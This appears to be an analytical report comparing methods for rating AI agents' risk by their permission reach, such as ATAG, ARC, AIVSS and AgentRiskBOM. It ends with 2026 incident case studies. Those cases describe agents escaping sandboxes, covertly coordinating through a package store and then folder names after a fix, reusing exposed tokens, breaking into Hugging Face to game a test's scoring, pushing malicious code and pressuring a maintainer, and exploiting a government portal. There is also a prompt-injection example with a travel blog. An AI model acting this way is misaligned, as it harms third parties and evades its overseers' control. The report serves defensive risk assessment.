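ATAG, which Gandhi and colleagues developed at Ben-Gurion University, extends the attack-graph program MulVAL to applications that combine several agents. An analyst lists which agents take input from users, which pass data to others, and which connect to outside services. ATAG draws the weaknesses from a database that the researchers built from three papers and their own experiments. The database had 44 records covering 37 language model versions. Where possible, a record includes the attack's success rate, such as 64% for one attack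 on a version of Llama 3.

Logical rules then connect the weaknesses. Under one rule, an agent is open to prompt injection if it takes user input, runs on a model with a particular known weakness, and doesn't clean its input. Another rule can then mark the next agent in the chain as exposed.

ATAG gives each path a score by multiplying along the chain. Where several rules lead to the same result, it uses the one with the highest score. This is close to *p*(*r*), without the severity. Each agent also gets a score of its own:

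> agent score = number of interactions × attack success rate

Using the number of interactions as a rough measure of impact has the same problem as counting nodes. At equal success rates, an agent that interacts with ten harmless agents would rank as riskier than one that interacts only with an agent that sends payments.

Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on the email responder and on a trip planner with three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. In the attack on the trip planner, the request included an instruction to favour a certain travel blog. Hidden text on the blog recommended a place the attacker had chosen, and the planner put it in the traveller's itinerary.

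ATAG's graphs included every step of both attacks, but the researchers had written the rules to describe these two attacks. The result shows that ATAG can represent such attacks, but not that it would find one its users hadn't thought of. The paper reports no numerical scores for either application, so there were none to compare with real harm, and it leaves larger systems to future work.

ATAG follows chains from agent to agent, but the facts it adds to MulVAL describe agents, tools and outside services, not the accounts behind the tools. Someone would have to add facts and rules for those accounts before ATAG could find A's path through the workflow maker's login.

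### The TrustX ARC questionnaire

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a questionnaire instead of a graph. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, system reach, blast radius, reversibility, data sensitivity and control over other agents.

ARC in effect rates an agent by its worst score on twelve properties. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any of them, or if it is fully autonomous and the user can only monitor it. Otherwise it is medium-risk if its highest score is 2, and low-risk if every score is 1. ARC also calculates an average and uses 1.5 as the threshold between low and medium, but this never changes the result. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, which already rules out the low tier.

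One of those properties is system reach. An agent scores 1 if it can access a single internal system, 2 for several, and 3 for systems in other domains or outside the company. ARC has no procedure for tracing chains of permissions, so the rating depends on how far the assessor traces them. An assessor who considered only A's three tools might score it no higher than 2 on any property, making A medium-risk. One who found the path to payments could give it 3 for authority to act, the score for agents that can carry out transactions, and A would be high-risk. ARC's only rule about chains is that a system of several agents takes the highest tier of any agent in it.

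Liu and colleagues apply the questionnaire to seven typical kinds of agent. Four come out as high-risk, three as medium-risk and none as low-risk. Some results are odd. An agent that makes purchases and payments is only medium-risk. It scores 1 for authority to act, although the rubric gives that score to agents that only read or advise. Going by the rubric's wording, it should be high-risk. A decision-support agent that does only advise is high-risk because it may handle regulated data.

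Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may interpret the rubric differently. They present their seven profiles as illustrations and did not test the scores against real systems or real harm.

### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). It scores individual security flaws, not whole agents. The assessor starts with the flaw's score under CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws, and raises it to reflect what the agent is like:

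> uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
>
> AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They include autonomy, the power of the agent's tools, long-term memory and the ability to switch identities. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak or missing safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

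In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a low CVSS score of 2.1. The factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 4.98, and the final score is 7.1, which is high. OWASP concludes that limiting the agent would help more than patching the flaw. But this assistant scores 0 for tools. Its high rating comes from properties such as memory and unpredictability, so AIVSS measures more than reach.

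OWASP tells assessors to consider harm to every system the agent can reach through its tools, delegation and other agents. It gives no method for finding those systems, though a permission graph could provide the list. A's path to payments contains no software flaw, so an assessor would first have to treat the excessive permissions as one.

With strong safeguards, the mitigation factor caps the score at 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is medium, however much damage the flaw could do.

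These numbers are based on expert judgement, not data on harm. In a December 2025 survey, OWASP contributors ranked access control violations as the most severe of ten risks. However, the ten average scores covered only 31% of the possible range, so the experts didn't distinguish sharply between the risks. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to calibrate it with reports from real deployments. It also warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because the gaps between them have no fixed meaning. The same objection seems to apply to the formula, which adds up ten factors scored in steps of 0.5.

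### If every agent rates high

In a connected company, nearly everything eventually reaches nearly everything else. A critic could argue that every agent will therefore get the top rating, making the ratings useless for deciding which agents to restrict.

Some evidence supports this. In the organisation that Heat-ray studied, almost every sampled machine was a dangerous starting point. ARC's seven examples include no low-risk agent. Before the uplift, three of OWASP's ten example flaws are critical, three are high, three are medium and one is low. After it, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, so they aren't a fair sample of what a company would find, but the uplift can only raise scores.

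Taking a maximum also raises ratings. If each of ARC's twelve dimensions had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, about 72% of agents would be high-risk (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). A worst-case score over hundreds of reachable actions has even more chances to reach the top rating.

Liu and colleagues answer a similar complaint, that ARC is too restrictive. They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, and that early warnings give developers time to add safeguards. This is a good reason not to average, but it doesn't help a company that has forty high-risk agents and time to review five. ARC's controls for high-risk agents include third-party validation and sometimes board approval, and these would quickly become formalities if every agent needed them.

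Sometimes the high ratings are correct. If one shared edge puts the payroll within reach of every agent, they all deserve a high rating until the company removes that edge. A network doesn't have to stay that connected. Heat-ray calculated that the changes it selected would have removed most of the dangerous starting points.

A company could rank its agents instead of sorting them into tiers. *SkillVetBench* treats its score mainly as a ranking for triage. A ranking distinguishes more dangerous agents from less dangerous ones even when all of them are dangerous, but it doesn't show whether the least dangerous one is safe enough.

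Limiting the length of paths would lower many ratings without changing what the agents can do. With a limit of three edges, A's reach falls from twelve nodes to eight, and payments, the customer database and the code repository all drop out. Its worst-case score falls from 100 to 50. Length also depends on how the analyst draws the graph. Connecting the maker's account directly to the support group's rights, without a node for the group, would make the payment path one edge shorter. A minimum path probability would be a better cutoff. With a minimum of 0.05, a path of five certain steps would count, but a path of five steps at 0.5 each would not, since its probability is about 0.03. This cutoff still relies on guessed probabilities, and retries can make an unlikely path likely.

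A severity threshold is safer. If only actions with a severity of at least 70 count, agent A has two: changing the code repository and sending payments. An agent whose paths all end in wikis and calendars has none, no matter how many it can reach. The threshold helps less in a company where most paths lead to the payroll.

Another option is to subtract the access that users already have without the agent. For A, this removes the code repository and the customer database, so its expected score falls from 120 to 50, while its worst case stays at 100. It would also lower the ratings of many ordinary assistants that can reach only what their users already can.

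But subtracting the user's own access makes the rating too low when the user is powerful. Suppose the payroll administrator has an assistant that works through the administrator's own login. The assistant adds no access, so its rating would be zero. Yet anyone who can plant text in a web page the assistant reads now has a chance of influencing payments, which they may not have had before.

It is better to count the risk that the agent adds:

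> added score = Σ *w*(*r*) × (*p*(*r*) with the agent − *p*(*r*) without it)

Say an outsider has a 1% chance of tricking the administrator into making a false payment, and a 6% chance once the assistant is there. The assistant's added score is 100 × 0.05 = 5, even though it adds no access. Caputo and colleagues describe a similar way to evaluate AI models, in which researchers measure how much more a model helps people make dangerous biological agents than an internet search does. They consider cybersecurity a promising field for such comparisons because its existing risks are fairly well understood. But few companies are likely to know either probability for their own payroll.

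The baseline also has to stay the same for every agent. Otherwise, if two agents have the same most likely path to payments, the first one installed adds 25 and the second adds nothing, so the order of installation decides which one looks dangerous. Comparing each agent with a company that has no agents avoids this.

An added score is probably the best guide to which agents to review first, but it shouldn't replace the worst case. The payroll assistant's added score of 5 might put it well down the list, but its worst case is still 100, which is reason enough to have a person approve every payment.

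## Keeping the rating current

Suppose the company makes both repairs to Agent A. The workflow gets its own account, which can edit only contact details, and the script-running agent stops reading A's tickets. A now reaches five nodes and has a worst-case score of 0. Three months later, an administrator reorganises the directory and moves the IT department's service accounts, including the workflow's, into the IT support group.

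For A, the move adds a single edge. But the group can still reset the payroll administrator's password, and the administrator can send payments:

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nodes within reach | 5 | 8 |
| Worst case | 0 | 100 |
| Expected score | 0 | 25 |

The expected score uses the same invented probabilities as before. Nobody changed A, its tools or the workflow, and the administrator may never have heard of A. Anyone still relying on the old rating would treat an agent with a path to payments as harmless.

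### What changes an agent's reach

Many people can change A's reach without touching A, and few of them would know that they had done so:

| Change | Example | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| A role or group gains a permission | The support group gets the right to restore deleted mailboxes | Directory administrators |
| A supplier alters a tool | An update lets the ticket tool attach files from shared drives | The supplier |
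| Somebody connects another agent | A new agent summarises tickets and emails customers | The team that installed it |
| Somebody issues a token | An engineer gives the workflow a key to the payroll system | The engineer |
| Data moves | A manager uploads a salary spreadsheet to the wiki | The manager |

A could already search the wiki, so the spreadsheet adds no edge to the graph and A still reaches the same nodes. But the spreadsheet makes reading the wiki more serious, so A's rating should rise.

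*AgentRiskBOM* calls a change in what a deployed agent is able or allowed to do "agentic authority drift", and notes that it can happen while the model, code and list of software components all appear unchanged. Its examples include weaker approval requirements, memory that starts to persist, and altered tool descriptions. The move into the support group is harder to notice than most of these because it leaves no trace in the agent's own settings.

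### Updating the calculation

When someone adds an edge, a program can update A's reach without repeating the whole search if it keeps a list of the nodes A can already reach. If the new edge leads from a listed node to an unlisted one, the program searches onward from the unlisted node and skips nodes already on the list. For the new group membership, it visits three nodes. Otherwise A's reach stays the same, and the program only stores the edge, because A might later reach the node where the edge starts.

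This takes little computation even over thousands of additions. Each node joins the list at most once, so the total work is about the same as one full search, plus a quick check for each added edge. Updating the expected score takes more work, since a new edge between two listed nodes can create a more likely path to something A could already reach.

Removals are harder. If the administrator takes the workflow's account back out of the support group, the program has to look for other routes before it deletes the group, the payroll administrator and payments from A's list, because the account might still belong to the support group through some other group.

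Loops cause errors in a shortcut that counts the edges to each listed node from other listed nodes and deletes a node when its count falls to zero. Suppose the payroll administrator and a deputy can reset each other's passwords, so A's list includes both. When the support group drops off the list, the administrator's count falls from two to one because the deputy's edge remains. The deputy's count stays at one because the administrator is still listed. Both stay on the list, along with payments, although A no longer has a path to any of them.

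A correct method removes from the list everything reachable through the deleted edge, then restores whatever the nodes still on the list can reach. In a densely connected network, this may mean rechecking most of the list, which saves little work over starting again.

Recalculating every rating from scratch is often practical, though. One search of the organisation in the Heat-ray study takes about 4.9 million small steps, so a thousand agents would take about 4.9 billion, which one computer could probably finish in several minutes. Missing a removed edge is also safer than missing an added one, because it makes the rating too high rather than too low. A company could therefore process additions immediately and leave removals to a full recalculation every night.

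### Scans, change notices and checks on each action

One way to keep the rating's data current is to scan every system at fixed intervals and rebuild the graph. A scan finds changes that nobody reported, because it reads the permissions themselves. But with a weekly scan, a new edge goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average and for up to seven. Scans can also miss short-lived access entirely, since a daily scan has only a 1 in 24 chance of catching a one-hour token issued at a random time.

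A company can instead have its directory and other systems send a notice of each change, then recalculate the affected ratings immediately. This could detect the workflow's new group within seconds. It requires a connection to every relevant system, and it misses changes in any system that doesn't send notices. It also produces many alerts, because one change to a large group can alter the rating of every agent with a path through it. Someone has to decide which alerts need attention.

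The remaining option is to check each action when the agent attempts it. *Bounded Agents* describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that blocks any call outside the agent's current permissions. The gateway also records which types of action the agent has taken in the session, so it can, for example, allow an agent to read confidential files or to email outsiders, but not both.

On a public set of 1,054 test attacks, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. It let through 60.4% of the other 510, because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. The rules also have to be complete, since 39.9% of the attempts to steal data succeeded when the researcher removed one forbidden pair of actions from the rules. An agent could also read the files in one session and send them in the next, because the gateway's memory ends with the session.

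The check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of calls on an idle laptop, excluding network delays. A bigger drawback is that the agent completed fewer tasks. Across 949 pairings of an ordinary task with a planted attack, the share of tasks it completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them.

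A gateway in front of A's tools wouldn't have detected the reorganised directory, because A's call to start the workflow looks the same before and after, and the workflow uses its new rights only behind the gateway. The company would need a second check between the workflow and the systems it uses.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic scan | All relationships that the scanner covers, whether or not anyone reported them | Changes since the last scan, and access that came and went | Collecting all the data each time |
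| Recalculation on each change | Changes in connected systems, almost at once | Changes in systems that send no notice | Connecting the systems and handling alerts |
| Check on each action | What the agent is attempting now | Effects behind the tool, and paths that nobody has tried yet | Useful work that it blocks |

Checks on individual actions can prevent harm, but they don't produce a rating, because they cover only the paths the agent has used. The best way to keep a rating current is probably to combine change notices with a regular full scan, which catches whatever the notices missed.

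### AgentRiskBOM's written records

A company also needs a record of what it originally approved, or it can't tell whether an agent has changed. *AgentRiskBOM*, published in June 2026, proposes a standard format. The model for it is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. The new format instead describes what an agent is allowed to do:

| Group of fields | Examples |
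|---|---|
| Identity | Owner, purpose, version, importance to the business |
| Model | Provider, version, where it runs |
| Prompts and policy | Fingerprints of the prompts, rules for changing them |
| Tools | Source, permissions, side effects, risk tier |
| Memory and data | Document sources, sensitivity, how long the agent keeps data |
| Orchestration | Maximum steps, access to code, browser and network |
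| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, required approvals, emergency stop |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, approvals and memory changes |
| Provenance | Who or what generated the record, when, and with what signature |

The record also covers the scope of the agent's credentials. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a text, so a reviewer can tell that a prompt has changed without reading it. Companies can mark fields as unknown, which makes the format easier to adopt but leaves gaps.

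The researchers filled in records for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT, OpenHands and CrewAI. Some write code, some answer questions from documents, and others consist of several agents working together. All 13 records fitted the format. For each of the three types, the groups of fields averaged more than 75% complete.

They then tested, without running any attacks, whether a reviewer could recognise 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories from the record. Noticing that an agent might leak its memory, for instance, requires fields for what it stores, how sensitive that is, how long it is kept and who logs it. The records had the necessary fields for every category of risk that applied to an agent, compared with 10.5% for a software bill of materials and 20.9% for an existing equivalent for AI models. The gap is unsurprising, because the older formats were designed for other purposes and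 the researchers wrote both the new format and the scenarios.

To test whether the records could reveal drift, the researchers made up to three random changes to each one. These included adding tools, widening permissions, raising autonomy, switching off logging and removing approvals. A program compared the old and new versions, found all 33 changes and classified each correctly.

The 33 changes were edits to the records themselves. Finding them shows that the program compares two documents correctly, which is useful for reviewing a planned release. It doesn't show that anyone would find a change that was never recorded, such as an engineer issuing a token. *AgentRiskBOM* acknowledges that its method depends on accurate declarations.

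Even an accurate record of A would probably have missed the directory reorganisation, because the record describes A's own tools and credentials, and the new membership belongs to the workflow's account. A company could get more from the format by using a scanner to fill in the current version from the live systems, then comparing it with the version that reviewers approved. The record would also have to include the accounts further along each path, such as the workflow's.

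The paper also gives each agent a risk score from 0 to 100, based on its autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outsiders, its memory and weaknesses in its governance. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71. The researchers checked the scores against a second method with different weights. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean both methods ranked the agents in the same order. But when each method gave every agent one of five risk labels, the two methods chose the same label only 46% of the time.

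The two methods rank agents by risk fairly similarly but agree poorly on how risky each agent is. If moving from "moderate" to "elevated" triggers a new review, the choice of formula could decide whether the review happens. Even if the methods agreed, that would not show that either predicts harm, since both use the same records. The researchers recommend using the score to set priorities and detect changes, not for automatic certification.

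### Limiting reach in advance

A company can forbid the changes that would make the old rating wrong instead of tracking every change. After the repairs, A could reach five nodes, and no edges led out of the group formed by A and those five. Any path from A to a node outside the group would have to include such an edge, so as long as nobody adds one, A can't reach anything new, however much the rest of the network changes.

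The company therefore only has to control new outgoing edges from six nodes. Moving the workflow's account into the support group would have needed approval, because the group is outside the boundary. Other crossings are harder to control. Anyone who connects a new agent to the ticket system adds one, and the directory's administrators may not know about it. Controlling crossings also doesn't protect a salary spreadsheet that someone puts on the wiki, because the wiki is already inside the boundary.

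To limit delegation as well, the company could rely on the theorem in *Bounded Agents*, from August 2026, that reach can't grow as agents pass work along. For the agent at position *i* in a chain of delegation, the paper defines reach as

> reach(*i*) = resources in scope(*i*) ∩ {*r* : damage(*r*) ≤ limit(*i*) − used(*i*)}

Here limit(*i*) is the agent's damage budget and used(*i*) is how much of it the agent has already used. When an agent delegates, the next agent's scope is the overlap between the delegating agent's scope and what the next agent's role permits. The limit can't rise, and the amount already used carries over.

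For example, suppose an agent's scope contains the wiki, the HR database and payments, with damage scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Its limit is 1 and it has used 0.3, so it has 0.7 left and can reach the wiki and the HR database. It delegates to a second agent whose role permits the wiki, payments and the code repository. The second agent can reach only the wiki, because the repository was never in the first agent's scope and the damage score for payments still exceeds the remaining 0.7.

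The proof assumes that the infrastructure, not the agents, calculates the scopes, that its running total is accurate, and that each resource keeps the same damage score along the whole chain. It doesn't cover an attacker who controls the gateway or can forge its signatures. The theorem also allows reach to stay the same at every handover, so a longer chain isn't necessarily safer.

That rule covers only a single session, so the same agent could start next month's session with wider permissions. *Bounded Agents* describes another system, Progent, which checks each change to an agent's policy. Progent automatically applies changes that narrow what the agent may do and asks for explicit approval of changes that widen it. Together, the two rules would keep an agent's direct permissions, and those of any agent it delegates to, within the limits that somebody approved.

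But neither rule would have kept A's rating valid. The workflow was in A's scope before the reorganisation and still is, and it still has the damage score that somebody gave it at deployment. The theorem still holds, even though the workflow is now far more dangerous. In Miller's terms, the reorganisation increased A's authority, while the theorem limits its permission. To keep the rating valid, the company also has to limit what the accounts behind A's tools can do.

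Companies seem reluctant to set even simple limits. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But only about a quarter chose defining what an agent is permitted to do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio explains that nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent, so companies plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do.

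### Agents that nobody registered

A company can't rate an agent it doesn't know about. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, reports that 82% of surveyed organisations had discovered in the past year at least one agent or workflow that their security or IT staff hadn't known about. The figure covers only agents and workflows that someone eventually found.

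Companies' confidence that they can see what their AI is doing is a poor guide to whether they can. Another article from the Cloud Security Alliance cites a 2026 survey in which 90% of organisations claimed to have visibility into their AI, while 59% said some of it operated outside their governance. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least 49% must have given both answers. In the survey that Zorz reports, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. About a quarter had found an agent connecting to a system without security approval.

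Monitoring network traffic may not reveal that a service has become an agent. Companies used to find unapproved software by watching for connections to unapproved websites, but tianpan.co's *Shadow Agents* (2026) explains that an agent inside an approved internal service produces the same kind of traffic as the service itself. A programmer might turn the service into an agent by adding three lines of code, and colleagues who review the code for bugs and security holes may not realise that the service now needs a risk assessment.

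The permission graph offers a partial remedy, because an unregistered agent still has to act through some account. If the company calculates the reach of every account that software could use, it has an upper limit on the reach of any agent using one of those accounts, before it knows the agent exists. An agent that runs under an employee's login can't use more permissions than the employee has. But the graph would lack the edges into the agent, so the company wouldn't know that a program with those permissions was reading web pages and might follow instructions in them.

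### Systems that belong to suppliers

Even for a registered agent, part of the path may run through a supplier's systems, and the graph shows only the connection into them. If the company rents its ticket system, for example, it can look up which of its own data the supplier may access, but not who at the supplier can use that access or which other services the supplier passes tickets to.

A careful analyst would assume that the supplier's system can use every permission the company has given it, and mark everything further along as unknown. The company can also ask, in the contract, for advance notice of changes. *AgentRiskBOM* includes fingerprints of tool descriptions among its fields, but these only reveal changes to the description. The supplier can rewrite the program behind a tool and leave its description unchanged.

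Some changes matter without adding or removing any connection. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital with AI systems from several suppliers. One system estimates how risky an operation will be for a patient. Another monitors patients afterwards and sets its alarm thresholds partly from that estimate. The supplier of the first system releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The monitoring system has not itself been changed, but it now receives scores that its makers never tested it with and may miss warning signs. A permission graph would not show the update, because the edge between the two systems is the same and only the scores passed along it differ.

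Providers can also turn ordinary software into an agent. Schnurr describes a general-purpose assistant whose provider adds the ability to plan and use outside tools. Once companies connect it to their information systems, it might start contributing to high-risk purposes that no one deployed it for. A reach rating made before the update would be wrong as soon as the new features went live.

### When the AI Act requires a new assessment

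The EU AI Act has its own trigger for reassessment, called a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change to an AI system, after it goes on the market or into service, that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. That assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

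Under Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a system changed in this way should count as a new system and go through a new conformity assessment. The recital gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Systems that continue to learn don't need reassessment for that reason alone if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them at the start.

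The trigger doesn't apply to Agent A, which isn't high-risk, but for Agent B it covers some changes in reach. If the company connected B's ranked list to a system that automatically rejects everyone outside the top five, and the provider hadn't planned for this, the change would probably count as substantial, because the recruiter would no longer review those candidates and the Act requires effective human oversight. The company might then take on the provider's obligations under Article 25. It is less clear whether the change would count as substantial if an administrator gave B's account access to the whole personnel system. That could affect B's compliance with the Act's cybersecurity requirements, but someone could argue that the administrator changed the directory rather than B.

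Even a simple change of settings can make it unclear whether a system needs reassessment. Schnurr imagines a retailer that uses an approved system to screen applicants and lowers the cut-off for its shortlist through the supplier's own settings page. The risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same. He also points out that providers can choose strategically how many changes to describe in the initial assessment, since those changes won't count as unforeseen later. A provider that wanted to avoid reassessment could list many tools that customers might add. The assessment would then have to cover them all, which is reasonable if the assessor actually examines what each tool can reach.

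Article 96 of the European Commission's consolidated text requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. The guidelines were still in preparation in June 2026, according to Schnurr.

### Drift in behaviour

An agent's behavior can also change while its permissions stay the same. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen. An agent may choose among tools that the provider documented and tested, which isn't a substantial modification. It may continue to train on data from its users, which could be a substantial modification if the provider hadn't assessed this beforehand. The hardest cases are changes that nobody planned, such as when an agent gradually accumulates memories that alter its decisions, or finds a new way to combine its tools.

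EU product law doesn't fit drift well. Nannini and colleagues describe a test from the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which a software update makes a product new if it alters the product's functions or performance in an unforeseen way, the danger increases or changes, and somebody then supplies the modified product. The test was written for separate updates, but drift has no clear date and nobody supplies the product again.

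They also argue that providers can't legally sell a high-risk agent whose drift they can't trace. To know whether an agent has changed substantially, a provider has to compare the agent's present behaviour with the behaviour originally assessed. But an agent's behaviour normally varies from one run to the next. If the provider keeps no record of the agent's memory, available tools and policies, and can't replay the agent's decisions, it can't distinguish this normal variation from a lasting change. It then can't show that the agent still meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging, human oversight and monitoring.

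Nannini and colleagues present this as the current legal position, but they wrote in April 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply that August. Those rules now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the argument is better read as a warning about what providers will need by then.

The claim that substantial modification is "unmeasurable by design" without a defined record of the agent's state is also slightly overstated. A provider could give a copy of the agent the same 1,000 test tasks every month. If the copy broke a rule in 10 tasks in January and 30 in June, the increase would probably not be due to chance, even if nobody could replay the agent's decisions. However, the copy would need the deployed agent's memory, or the test would miss the drift that memory causes. The test also wouldn't explain the change, so the provider might still not know how to correct it.

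As a practical remedy, Nannini and colleagues propose that providers save versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at regular intervals, monitor its behaviour against the original assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a set threshold. The saved list of tools would also help anyone updating a reach rating, although it wouldn't include the accounts those tools use.

A worst-case reach score is less sensitive to drift than the Act's requirements are, because it is already calculated as if the agent will do anything it can. Drift matters more to the expected score, whose probabilities depend partly on behaviour. It also matters wherever an analyst has left out an edge because of a test. If the company had kept the script-running agent connected to A's tickets because the agent ignored planted instructions in every trial, the trials would justify that decision only for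 the model tested. When the supplier replaced the model, the company would have to repeat the test or put the edge back.

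## What incidents show about each rating

In 2026, several AI agents got into systems that nobody had meant them to reach, so both ratings can be checked against real events. A rating passes if someone using it with only the information available before the incident would have put the agent in a high tier or seen a path to the system the agent affected.

These agents were running in training, tests or internal research, and Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act largely excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market. It is therefore fairer to the Act to ask how it would classify a product with the same purpose.

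### Where existing access was enough

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be cut off from one another and from the rest of the network. In May 2026, agents in many sandboxes used the same credential to install software from Artifactory, an internal package store. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that needed a protein database file for its task but couldn't get it. The agent guessed that an agent in another sandbox might have the file and saved a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the store as a message board.

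The agents could do this without exploiting any flaw, because their shared credential let them write to the store and read from it. The Act would have given no warning, since Annex III lists neither looking up proteins nor filling in spreadsheets. A permission graph could have given one, but only if it had edges for text that one agent writes and another reads. Those edges would have connected all the agents that used the store to one another, much as the ticket system connects Agent A to the script-running agent.

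OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in early July. By 8 July agents were passing messages again, this time through folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Removing the credential had blocked one way for the agents to communicate but had not removed the connection between them.

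A more serious case occurred while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 with the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model had deliberately been given internet access. According to AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

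Anyone on the internet can propose a change to a public software project, so the model needed no special permission. Its reach rating would have been very high, but just as high as that of any other agent with open internet access. The attack also depended on whether the maintainer gave in, and a graph of accounts includes that decision only if an analyst adds an edge for it.

In this incident, the agent's purpose was a better warning than the Act's list of high-risk uses. Annex III doesn't include hacking, but anyone who reads that an agent's job is to attack computers would know it could be dangerous. AISI knew both the agent's purpose and what it could reach, yet CyberScoop quotes it as saying that the model acted "to an extent and severity that we did not anticipate."

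Some agents used credentials that others had left accessible. CyberScoop also reports that in an outside test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to recover accounts by reusing GitHub tokens left by another agent. During OpenAI's training in May, an agent with permitted web access found a publicly exposed token belonging to a user of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agent used the token to search for a file it needed.

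Whether this counts as permitted reach is debatable. The token worked, so the agent didn't have to break anything, but nobody had given it the token. A rating should probably include such access, because an agent that can read a working key can use it. A company can scan its own computers for stored keys, but it can't list every key that strangers have exposed on the web. An agent that can browse freely can therefore reach an unknown number of other people's accounts.

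This kind of access seems to have mattered a lot in 2026. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that they mostly got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. The agents had a sandbox and the package store, but weren't supposed to have internet access. Some had accidentally been given tasks that were impossible to solve. They began looking for ways to cheat, found the message board, and eventually broke into Hugging Face. The path they took, in simplified form, was:

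```
Test agent
└── package store (may install software)
    └── internet (through a previously unknown flaw)
        └── Hugging Face users' accounts (exposed credentials)
            └── Hugging Face's production systems (further flaws)
                └── production credentials and private code
```

By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program.

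No single company could have drawn the agents' whole path from its own records. If OpenAI had drawn a graph of permitted reach before the test, the graph would have ended at the package store and the other agents that used it. It would have left out the internet, which could be reached only through a flaw that nobody knew about. A graph drawn by Hugging Face would have shown what its users' accounts could do, but not that OpenAI's agents would be using those accounts. A third company's systems were also involved. Willison (2026) quotes the technology chief of Modal, which rents out sandboxes, as saying that one of Modal's customers had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code, and that the agent used it.

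OpenAI did have reason to draw the edge from the package store to the internet, though. Agents had used a flaw in the store to get online by 26 May, and starting on 26 June they used another to take administrator control of it. OpenAI then blocked the vulnerable parts and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. A map based only on known flaws would have included the edge in June and dropped it after the repairs, just before agents found a new flaw and got out again. After two such episodes in six weeks, it would have been safer to keep the edge and mark it as likely.

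A rating also has to affect what people do. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to the improvised message board, and they traced it to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The Act's list would also have missed this case, since testing a model's hacking skills isn't a listed use. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models come closer to covering it, but they are based on what a model can do, so they don't count as a success for rating by purpose.

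### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website had a harmless purpose, which was to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models have. On 19 June 2026, it tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency and failed. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

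The agent had no account or password for the portal. It found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials.

Neither rating would have identified the portal as a risk. Research on health spending isn't a listed high-risk use, and the agent's permitted reach would have included only pages any visitor can read. A count of direct permissions would have raised even less concern, because reading public statistics looks like the safest permission an agent could have.

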